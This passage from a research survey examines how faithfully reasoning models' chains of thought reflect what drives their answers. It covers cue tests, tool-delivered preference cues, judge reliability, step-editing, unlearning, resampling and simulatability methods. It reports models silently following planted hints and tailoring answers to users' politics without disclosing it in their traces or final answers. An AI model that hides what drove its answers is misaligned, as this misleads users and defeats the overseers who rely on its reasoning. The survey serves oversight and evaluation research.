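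| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge cues that involved breaking rules. Young had expected them to acknowledge the subtler cues least. He suggests that safety training may encourage models to flag ethical violations, which is plausible but untested. The wording of the unethical cue may also have contributed, because it explicitly told the model to use the information.

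The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. A single model's rate could vary even more between types of cue. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the sycophancy cues that changed its answer and 96.4% of the grader cues that did, so its overall rate depends heavily on how many of each the evaluator includes.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young says the likely causes include his more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledging a cue. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so neither number is a good estimate of how DeepSeek-R1 behaves in ordinary use.

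Young also searched for cue-related keywords in the trace and in the final answer. They appeared in roughly 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway, so Young's description of this as suppression seems too strong. Still, users who see only the final answer will usually not learn about a cue, even when the trace acknowledges it.

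### Cues that arrive through tools

In all of these tests the cue is part of the prompt. Models that work as agents also read emails, files and web pages through software tools, and something in these may sway them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) covers this with a test called FACE-Eval, run on 15 open-weight models. The test has 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

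The cues here suggest what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue can be an explicit summary of the user's views or raw material, such as Slack messages or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

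Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. The trace has to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. A trace that notes the user's politics once and then simply argues for the matching side would pass many earlier tests but fail this one. They report three rates:

- the follow rate, which is the share of answers that match the cued preference;
- the commitment rate, which is the share of those matching answers whose trace records the decision to tailor;
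- silent adoption, which is the follow rate × (1 − the commitment rate).

If a model follows half of the cues and records the decision in 60% of those cases, its silent adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all cases. A model that follows 10% of the cues and never records the decision has a silent adoption rate of only 10%. The silent adoption rate therefore measures how often the problem occurs, which the commitment rate can't do.

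In all 15 models, the commitment rate was lower when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and lower when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was higher for tool cues in every model, by 3 to 21 points. The raw material was somewhat harder to interpret, but explicit summaries still had higher commitment rates among cues that models had rated about equally clear.

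Gema and colleagues tried to increase disclosure by telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This instruction narrowed the gap in silent adoption between cues from tools and cues in the user's message for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that they became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

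Some of the silent adoption may be coincidence. Each scenario appears once with each preference, so a model that ignored the cue and always argued for the same side would match it half the time. The follow rates, pooled across models, were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only cases where the model was noncommittal without the cue, but a model can hedge on one run and lean to one side on the next. If models tend to ignore tool outputs, coincidental matches would raise silent adoption for those cues in particular. I therefore put less weight on the size of the gap than on its consistency across models.

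### Looking for unfaithful traces without a planted cue

Few real prompts contain a planted hint, such as a statement that a professor prefers option B. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" Unless the two are equal, exactly one answer should be yes. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, giving a reasonable-looking argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and wrote arguments to fit, without mentioning the bias.

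The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. Claude's low rate is compatible with its 25% acknowledgement rate, which covers only answers that an influence is known to have changed. The contradiction rate covers all pairs of questions, most of which may have involved no such influence. Paired questions also miss any bias that leaves the two answers consistent, such as a habit of overestimating the length of famous rivers. A contradiction can result from the model recalling different figures on different occasions rather than from unfaithful reasoning, so it matters that the pattern was systematic.

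### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement

Suppose the professor cue points to B, and the model switches to B after writing that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis also supports B. The trace mentions the cue but presents the answer as independent of it. Evaluators disagree about how to score such a trace, and the choice can change the results considerably.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases from 12 models in three ways. A keyword search with 38 patterns gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. A two-stage method, in which three judge models voted on the traces the keyword search did not match, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 as the sole judge gave 69.7%. The differences were much larger for some cues and models.

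| | Two-stage method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy cue | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata cue | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks as the most faithful of the 12 models under the two-stage method, but in the bottom half when Sonnet is the classifier. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. This analysis doesn't support the claim in *Lie to Me*, based on the same data, that relative rankings are stable across classifiers.

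For the sycophancy cue, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases. Agreement can arise by chance when a method says "yes" to nearly everything, so Young also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each method found an acknowledgement, the two would agree about 53.7% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06, which is barely better than chance. In almost all the disagreements, only the two-stage method found an acknowledgement (883 cases, compared with 2 where only Sonnet did).

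Most of this probably comes from the keyword stage. Sonnet and the panel both judged whether the trace depended on the cue, but a match on a phrase like "professor suggested" classified the trace before the panel saw it. The two-stage method therefore mainly measures whether the trace mentions the cue, while Sonnet's judgments are meant to measure whether the trace presents the cue as a reason.

Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better to me for judging faithfulness. All of these answers had moved to the cued option, so a trace that presents the answer as independently reached is probably wrong about where it came from. A mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a cue was present. But Sonnet's judgments can be doubtful too. In Young's example for the metadata cue, Sonnet counts a remark that an answer fits the "expected format" as a reference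 to the metadata. Without human labels, we can't tell which method made fewer mistakes.

Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with human labels on 80% of traces, as mentioned earlier, but a judge that always answered "no acknowledgement" would have agreed on 84%. Only 36% of the acknowledgements their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. In a sample of 100 traces, that is about 16 real acknowledgements and 14 reported ones, with 5 in common. The totals are close, so the overall rate may be roughly right, but the judge's verdict on any one trace is unreliable. GPT-4o did better on the same sample, with 87% agreement and 80% of its reported acknowledgements correct.

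### The objection that omission is only incompleteness

Even a perfect judge can't determine whether a trace that omits the cue is unfaithful or, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, merely incomplete. A cue test checks only for the factor the experimenter planted, so it fails any trace that leaves that factor out, even if every step in the trace contributed to the answer. It can also pass a trace that mentions the cue when something else drove the decision. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but isn't the same as faithfulness. They also worry that developers who rely on it will train models to mention artificial cues without making the rest of the reasoning more accurate.

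Their first piece of evidence is that many of the same traces that didn't mention the cue passed other faithfulness tests, which replace the trace with filler or make the model unlearn a step. In some models, more than half of these traces passed. Their other evidence comes from a measure based on repeated sampling and an analysis of how the cue influences the answer.

#### Sampling more than one trace

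If a trace omits the cue because of compression, they reason, then another attempt at the same question might include it. They generated 128 responses to each question with a cue and kept the n responses that gave the cued answer. If c of those acknowledge the cue, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one acknowledgement is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They average this over questions. Suppose 40 responses give the cued answer and 4 of them acknowledge the cue. Then faithful@1 is 0.10, and faithful@16 is 0.88.

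With the professor cue, Gemma's faithful@16 was close to 0.9, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square cues, the small models' scores hardly rose as k increased. The larger Llama 3.3 70B also improved mainly with the professor cue, but Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with all three. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor cue as a sign of incompleteness, and the flat curves as something closer to real unfaithfulness. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as more worth acknowledging than tags or squares.

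The contrast is real, but differences in how often responses acknowledge each cue could produce it without that explanation. The measure has to rise with k whenever at least one response acknowledges the cue, and it rises faster when acknowledgements are more common. If each Gemma response independently acknowledged the cue at the rate in the table of 500 science questions, at least one of 16 responses would do so 97% of the time with the professor cue (a 20% rate) and 12% of the time with the metadata cue (a 0.8% rate). This resembles the contrast between a steep curve and a nearly flat one. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every cue, apart from differences in the base rates, but here the base rates differ by a factor of about 25.

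The researchers accept that faithful@k can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful. A model might use the cue in its reasoning every time but only sometimes mention it, or it might give an accurate account on some runs and a misleading one on others. The score would be the same in both cases.

#### Tracing the cue's influence through the trace

The mediation analysis tests whether a silent trace has any part in the cue's effect. A cue can change the answer directly, because the model reads it in the question, or indirectly, because it changes the trace and the trace changes the answer. The researchers separate these by mixing questions and traces from the two runs. Let p be the probability that the model gives the cued answer:

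direct effect = p(question with cue, original trace) − p(question without cue, original trace)

indirect effect = p(question without cue, trace written with the cue present) − p(question without cue, original trace)

Suppose p is 0.10 with the plain question and its original trace. If we add the cue to the question but keep that trace, p rises to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. If we instead use the plain question with the trace the model wrote when it saw the cue, p is 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35.

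Zaman and Srivastava applied this method to traces that did not mention the cue. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the metadata cue, and generally smaller with the black squares. For Qwen3-32B, however, the indirect effect of the metadata cue was negative. Its traces made the cued answer less likely, so the cue seems to have influenced the answer despite them.

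These results are good evidence that the silent traces often contributed to the answer, but weaker evidence that the traces were honest. In the examples that Zaman and Srivastava give, some traces written under a cue introduce false statements. One reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, and another passes over correct options on the way to the cued one. A model that reads such an argument back will become more likely to give the answer it supports. The trace then contributes to the answer, as a faithful trace should, but a reader would still think that the facts led the model to that answer, rather than the professor's suggestion.

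### What a silent trace tells its reader

The objection does change how one should describe the results. An acknowledgement rate of 25% means that when a particular kind of cue changed the answer, three traces in four did not mention it, not that 75% of the traces were false. This is still a serious failure for a reader who needs to know what an answer rests on, because the cue changed the answer and a short clause would have been enough to mention it.

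Lack of space also seems unlikely to explain most failures to mention the cue. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that tight token limits cause many of these omissions, but Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting the cue tended to be longer than those mentioning it. Among Young's 12 models, the one with the longest traces ranked tenth for acknowledging the cue, and the one with the second-shortest traces ranked second.

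Sampling again doesn't help a reader who has only one trace and can't query the model. When the professor cue changed Gemma's answer, only about one trace in five acknowledged it, so a single trace would usually not mention the cue. Someone who can query the model could generate 16 traces and treat a mention in any of them as a warning. This takes little compute and is probably worthwhile for important decisions, but it would do little to detect cues like the metadata tags. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that showing traces can be unfaithful doesn't explain how to tell whether a specific trace is, and it tests methods for doing so.

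How reassuring silence should be depends on the acknowledgement rate. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that some outside influence changed an answer, and that traces never report an influence that wasn't there. If the model acknowledges 25% of such influences, then after reading a silent trace she should put the chance at

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7) ≈ 24%

The model's silence gives her very little information. If the model acknowledged 90% of such influences, the same calculation would give about 4%, and silence would be quite informative. But it is hard to know which rate to use. In Young's data, the rate ranged from 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer to 79.4% for a stolen answer key, and an influence that nobody planted may not resemble either.

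## Changing the steps to see which ones the answer depends on

A cue test changes the question and checks what the trace mentions. An evaluator can also keep the question and change the trace, by cutting it short, planting a mistake in it or having the model write the next step again. If the answer changes, it probably depended on the altered part. These tests can show whether the written steps affected the answer, which a cue test doesn't measure.

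### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of this kind. The table applies them to the trace "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens. 48 minus 9 is 39."

| Test | What the model reads before it answers | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens." | Steps written after the answer was already settled |
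| Inserted mistake | "Four boxes of 12 make 46 pens.", then its own continuation | Steps that the model ignores |
| Paraphrase | "At 12 pens a box, four boxes hold 48.", then its own continuation | Information hidden in the choice of words |
| Filler tokens | A row of dots | Useful computation that the steps don't describe |

The researchers ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences. For early answering, they cut each trace after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. They then plotted how often the early answer matched the answer after the full trace, and used the area over the curve as the score. A score of 0 means the model gave the same answer wherever they cut the trace. They scored the test with inserted mistakes the same way.

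| Questions | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on school science. On the logic questions, the model's answers depended heavily on its traces, but the traces barely improved their accuracy. Inserting mistakes gave higher scores than early answering on all eight sets, probably because a mistake can push the model towards a wrong answer, while cutting the trace short only removes steps that could help.

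The multiple-choice format can hide the effect of a mistake. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as the closest option, but 7.2% is closer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its original answer, the test would have recorded that the mistake made no difference.

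Replacing the trace with dots did not raise accuracy above the model's accuracy with no trace, so the extra computation alone did not help. Paraphrasing the trace hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that its exact wording did not contain hidden information useful to the model. Both results are reassuring about that model, but they are little evidence about current models that developers have trained to write much longer traces.

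Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. They concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. But a larger model can answer more of these questions without a trace, so the comparison doesn't separate faithfulness from ability.

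The same problem affects results for newer models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 100 grade-school maths problems with and without a trace. The trace changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek was right 98% of the time with a trace, so its 44% mostly reflects problems that it got wrong without one. Its higher figure doesn't show that DeepSeek is more honest than Claude.

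When Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's faithfulness score rose from 27% to 89%. Sampling more traces from the same prompt at the same settings should barely change the average. The accuracy reported for the same condition, 74.3%, is also impossible with exactly 100 problems, so some data probably went missing. A fault in collecting or extracting the answers seems more likely than a change in how Claude reasoned. The test counts any mismatch between two extracted answers as faithfulness, so a formatting failure can raise the score.

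### Repairs and unnatural text

If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have ignored the trace or corrected the error. Suppose an evaluator changes 48 to 46 in the pen puzzle, and the model continues, "Wait, 4 times 12 is 48," before answering 39. The model must have used the altered step to notice the mistake, yet under this test the unchanged answer counts as a sign that it ignored its steps. Reasoning models are especially likely to do this because they often recheck their work. A model can also correct the error without writing the correction down, by working out 48 again inside the network.

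A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model relied on the altered step. Models rarely see rows of dots in place of reasoning, so the unusual input may itself affect the answer, and on two of the question sets long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy. A model that adopts a planted mistake may just be following the text it was given, even if it would otherwise have reached its original answer without using that step.

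Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to learn how the model actually reasoned. They meant each test to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful. Even a trace that clearly affects the answer can mislead. For example, a model influenced by a professor's hint can write a false argument for the hinted option and then rely on it.

### Erasing a step from the model's parameters

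After a sentence saying that metals conduct electricity is deleted from a trace, the model can still retrieve that fact from its *parameters*, the numbers it learned in training, which stay fixed while it answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to erase the content of a step from the parameters.

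The researchers had the model write a trace and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model for five rounds to make the content words in that sentence less likely. They changed only a part of each layer that earlier studies had linked to stored facts, and added a penalty to keep the copy's behaviour on other text close to the original's. Then they asked the altered copy for an answer without letting it write a trace.

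They count a trace as faithful if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer. They also give each step i a score between 0 and 1 for how much probability it removes from the original answer:

score(i) = p(original answer | original model) − p(original answer | model with step i erased)

If erasing a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.8 to 0.3, the step scores 0.5.

Across four small models and four question sets, erasing at least one step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces. Inserting mistakes changed the answer for 16% to 65%, and had the smaller effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests that edit only the text may underestimate faithfulness.

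Some of the difference may come from side effects of the erasures. The erasures barely affected general knowledge, lowering scores on a broad exam by at most 0.3 points. On 20 other questions from the same set, between 95% and 99.5% of the altered models' answers stayed the same. But a trace had about five steps and passed if erasing any one of them changed the answer. If each erasure had a 3% chance of changing an answer for unrelated reasons, about 14% of traces would pass by accident (1 − 0.97⁵). The risk is probably higher for the question being tested, because erasing a sentence about metals is more likely to disturb another fact about metals than a fact about birds. A good control would be to erase a sentence that is on the same topic but was not written by the model.

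The researchers found that stronger erasure correlated with more changed answers (0.935), and they take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. This is weak evidence because stronger erasure would also do more unintended damage.

The erasure test measures something different from early answering. Tutek and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace. Early answering would tend to count these traces as unnecessary, but they can still pass the erasure test. Suppose a model has stored the fact that metals conduct electricity, uses it to settle on an answer before writing a trace, and then states the fact in the trace. The written sentence contributed nothing to the answer, but it accurately describes the knowledge the model used. If faithfulness means agreement between the trace and the process, the erasure test arguably comes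 closer to measuring it than early answering does.

Zaman and Srivastava applied both kinds of test to traces that had failed to mention a cue, and the results depended on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable traces passed the erasure test on every question set and with every cue. Gemma 3 4B did worse on the erasure test but better on a version of the filler test in which a trace passes if replacing it with three dots changes the answer. Gemma seems to have relied more on the written trace, and Llama more on knowledge it could use without the trace.

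The steps that people found convincing only weakly matched the steps that mattered under erasure. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how well a step supported the model's answer, using a sample of 100 cases. The correlation between these ratings and the erasure scores was 0.15, or 0.27 after they removed steps whose erasure had made the original answer more likely. Noise in the scores would lower the correlation, but the result fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

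A trace may still be faithful even if erasing a step doesn't change the answer. The erasure may have missed the relevant knowledge, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Arithmetic is also harder to erase than facts, so the method is a poor fit for the long mathematical traces that reasoning models write.

### Resampling from each step

Resampling avoids both unnatural text and damage to the model. The evaluator keeps a trace up to some point and has the model generate the rest many times. Each continuation, or *rollout*, is text the model could have produced anyway.

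Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The traces came from ten difficult maths problems and had an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 rollouts that began after it and 100 that began just before it, so that the model could write something else in its place. Some of the replacements meant much the same as the original, so the researchers discarded these and compared the final answers of the rest:

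importance(i) = D_KL[answers when another sentence replaces i ‖ answers when i is present]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(answer) × log(p(answer) / q(answer))

Suppose a model answers either 39 or 37. Each answer has a probability of 50% without a certain sentence, and adding the sentence raises the probability of 39 to 90%. The importance of the sentence is then 0.51, using natural logarithms. It would also be 0.51 if the sentence had raised the probability of 37 to 90% instead, because the score measures the size of a change but not its direction.

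One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the right answer is 19. The model's reasoning was leading to 20 until sentence 13, where it planned to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the share of rollouts that reached 19. Early answering didn't detect this effect because the model had not yet done the calculation right after sentence 13.

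The two methods also give different results for which kinds of sentence matter. With early answering, calculations account for most of the measured importance. With resampling, plans and expressions of doubt were more important on average than calculations or recalled facts. This makes sense if a calculation follows almost automatically from the plan before it. The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that the outcome was uncertain. On easier problems, few sentences of any kind would have changed the answer.

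A model may bring an idea back after an evaluator removes it. If the model did not decide to convert to decimal at sentence 13, it might do so at sentence 16, and the rollouts would still reach the answer 19. Ordinary resampling would then make the idea look less important than it was. *Thought Branches* (2025) defines a sentence's *resilience* as how many times a researcher must intervene to stop its content from reappearing. It also introduces a measure of importance that compares the original trace only with traces that never contain that content.

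### Step importance as advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also use rollouts, but they define a step's importance as the amount by which it raises or lowers the probability of one particular answer. They take the definition from reinforcement learning, where it is called the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the steps so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will end with the same answer as the original trace. Q(s, a) is that probability once the model has written step a. If 70% of rollouts started just before a step end in 39, and 95% of those started just after it do, the step's advantage is 0.25. A negative advantage means the step made the original answer less likely. The researchers also calculate a version based on the probability of a correct answer.

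They generated 50 rollouts at every step, which is too few to detect small changes by comparing one step with the next. In the worst case, such a comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step. They therefore assume that the probability stays level for stretches of the trace and then jumps, and use an algorithm to find the jumps. This lets them pool the rollouts on either side of a jump, so a level stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts.

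A step is *consequential* if its jump has at least a 95% probability of being larger than 0.1 in either direction and can be traced to that step alone. The 0.1 threshold applies to the difference between two pooled stretches because, without pooling, random variation between neighbouring estimates would often exceed it.

The labels seem reliable. When Du and colleagues identified consequential steps with half of the rollouts and checked them with the other half, between 97% and 99% held up. Labels made by comparing each step with the next held up only 10% to 36% of the time. The method handles gradual change least well. In simulations where the probability climbed evenly over ten steps, it still singled out one step as consequential 67% of the time. The researchers estimate that between 4% and 13% of real traces contain climbs like this, depending on the model. The method also needs many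 rollouts, 15,000 for a trace of 300 steps.

The main example is a trace on a competition geometry problem, in which the model checks itself twice. At step 220 it writes, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup," which has no effect on the probability of its final answer. At step 305 it writes, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This leads it to find a sign error in the position of that point, and the probability of its final answer rises from about 52% to about 94%.

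Du and colleagues think a reader can't tell from the text of the two steps which is more important. That is a little strong, because the later step identifies a specific possible source of the error. But a long trace can contain many specific suspicions that turn out to be wrong, and a reader who doesn't know where the error is would struggle to pick out the right one.

Consequential steps made up only about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. On the hardest competition problems, almost every response contained at least one. Fewer responses to easier problems contained one, presumably because the model was likely to reach the same answer whatever it wrote next.

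### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

Du and colleagues then tested whether judge models could find the consequential steps by reading. They gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate the step's advantage. To score a judge, they ranked the steps by its estimates and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. The area is 1 if all the consequential steps come first and about 0.02 if the ranking is random.

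Because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts, even a perfect judge would score below 1. The researchers estimated a *noise ceiling* of about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about 0.065 on the main question sets, which is better than chance but only a ninth of the ceiling. On a separate set of competition problems, it scored a sixth of the ceiling.

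The researchers also trained *critics*, language models fitted to the rollout results. On the main question sets, the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 for responses with wrong answers, about half the ceiling. For responses with right answers, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, although the ceiling was at least 0.51. Among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses, compared with 8% to 16% in right ones.

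Part of this gap may arise because models often reached a wrong answer by suddenly stating it at the end, and a critic can learn to flag that step without understanding the argument. Mistakes may also be easier to recognise than good ideas. The gap also depends on how importance is defined. When Du and colleagues measured importance by changes in the probability of a *correct* answer, the critics did worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones.

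A step's importance is hard to judge from a trace because it depends on what the model would have written otherwise. "48 minus 9 is 39" has a high advantage if the model often gets that subtraction wrong and almost none if it always gets it right, but the sentence looks the same in both cases. Training may help partly by teaching a critic where a particular model tends to go wrong. The low scores therefore show that readers could not reliably tell which steps had changed the outcome, not that the traces were false.

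This is a problem for anyone who uses a judge or a process reward model to identify the steps that led to a right answer. Stronger judges might do better, since the judges in this study improved with size and had at most 32 billion parameters. But the largest critic was no better than the smallest at this task, so the text may not contain much more information about which steps mattered.

### Necessary steps with zero advantage

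A step can be essential to an argument and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression by working out its parts. If the model is good at this, its rollouts reach the right answer from any point, so no step raises the probability of getting it right. Yet a mistake in one of the parts could have made the final answer wrong.

They show how advantage relates to a measure that compares a step only with its alternatives. If π is the probability that the model writes step a at that point, then

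A_alternatives(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π)

Suppose the model writes "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens" 90% of the time and then always reaches 39. The other 10% of the time, it writes something else and reaches 39 in only 20% of those cases. Before the step, the probability of 39 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92, so the step's advantage is 0.08, which is below the threshold for a consequential step. Compared with its alternatives, however, the step raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.08 / 0.1, or 0.8.

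The comparison with alternatives seems more useful for finding the steps an answer depends on, but it is hard to estimate. If the model almost always writes the same step, few rollouts contain an alternative, and the evaluator has to decide which rewordings count as different. For this reason, Du and colleagues did not test it. Bogdan and colleagues attempt a similar comparison by filtering for different meanings, and they face the same difficulty when the model is very predictable.

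This also affects how to interpret one of Du and colleagues' broader findings. With Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode on, 61% of responses were likely to be correct from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to respond. But each rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning the model writes after that step. A high probability at the start could mean that the model already has the answer, or that the reasoning it writes reliably leads to it.

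### What a cue does to the steps

Du and colleagues also applied their method to a cue test. They took 100 online posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where the community had clearly decided that they were. They gave each post to Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on, once unchanged and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thinks the author is not in the wrong. The cue raised the share of answers that sided with the author from 37% to 95%.

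With the cue, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the share of steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. Both figures also fell for posts on which the model had already sided with the author, so the change in answers can't explain all of the drop.

An ordinary cue test would pass a trace that acknowledges the expert's opinion as a reason for the answer. In most of these responses, however, no step changed the probability of the answer much, not even a step that mentioned the expert. The cue may have settled the answer before the model wrote anything. Or the model may have needed to write out its reasoning but followed the expert so reliably that no single step stood out. The rollouts can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model finishes its reasoning in every rollout. Asking for an answer immediately after the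 cue, with no trace, would help tell them apart.

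## Testing whether the reasoning helps predict the model's behaviour

If a trace accurately describes how a model decides, someone who has read it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. A simulatability test measures how much reading the trace improves those predictions, without editing or resampling the trace as some other tests do. It also works on explanations that a model writes after its answer, which most of the studies below used.

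### Measuring the gain

An observer, who can be a person or another language model, makes each prediction twice. In the protocol in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer first sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related one. The observer then predicts again after also seeing the model's explanation of its first answer.

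gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a model approves or refuses loans, and an observer predicts 100 of its decisions. She gets 60 right without the model's explanations and 72 right with them, a gain of 12 percentage points. The score without explanations is needed for comparison, because an observer who would have got 72 right anyway has learned nothing from the explanations.

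Earlier studies asked the observer to predict the same answer that the explanation was about. An explanation ending in "so this applicant should be refused" then gives the answer away, whatever the rest of it says. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They don't consider leaking a fault, but they wanted to stop it from dominating the score. Their method checks whether the observer can name the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. It then calculates the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and gives the two groups equal weight:

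adjusted gain = (gain with leaking explanations + gain with the others) / 2

Suppose the loan figures came from a test of this older kind, and 80 of the 100 explanations leaked and accounted for all 12 extra correct predictions. The gain is 15 points for the leaking group and zero for the other 20, so the adjusted gain is 7.5 points. This is positive even though the explanations that didn't leak gave no help, so reporting the two groups separately is more informative. When 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage can make the averaging ineffective.

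Reasoning traces usually end by stating the answer, so nearly all of them would reveal it to an observer who is supposed to predict it. Asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a different question avoids most of this problem.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test of *counterfactual simulatability* on this idea, with two scores:

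precision = share of the reader's predictions that match the model's answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions the reader can predict

Both scores cover only related questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is higher when those questions are more varied, so "Humans do not consume meat" scores higher on it than "Muslims do not consume pork".

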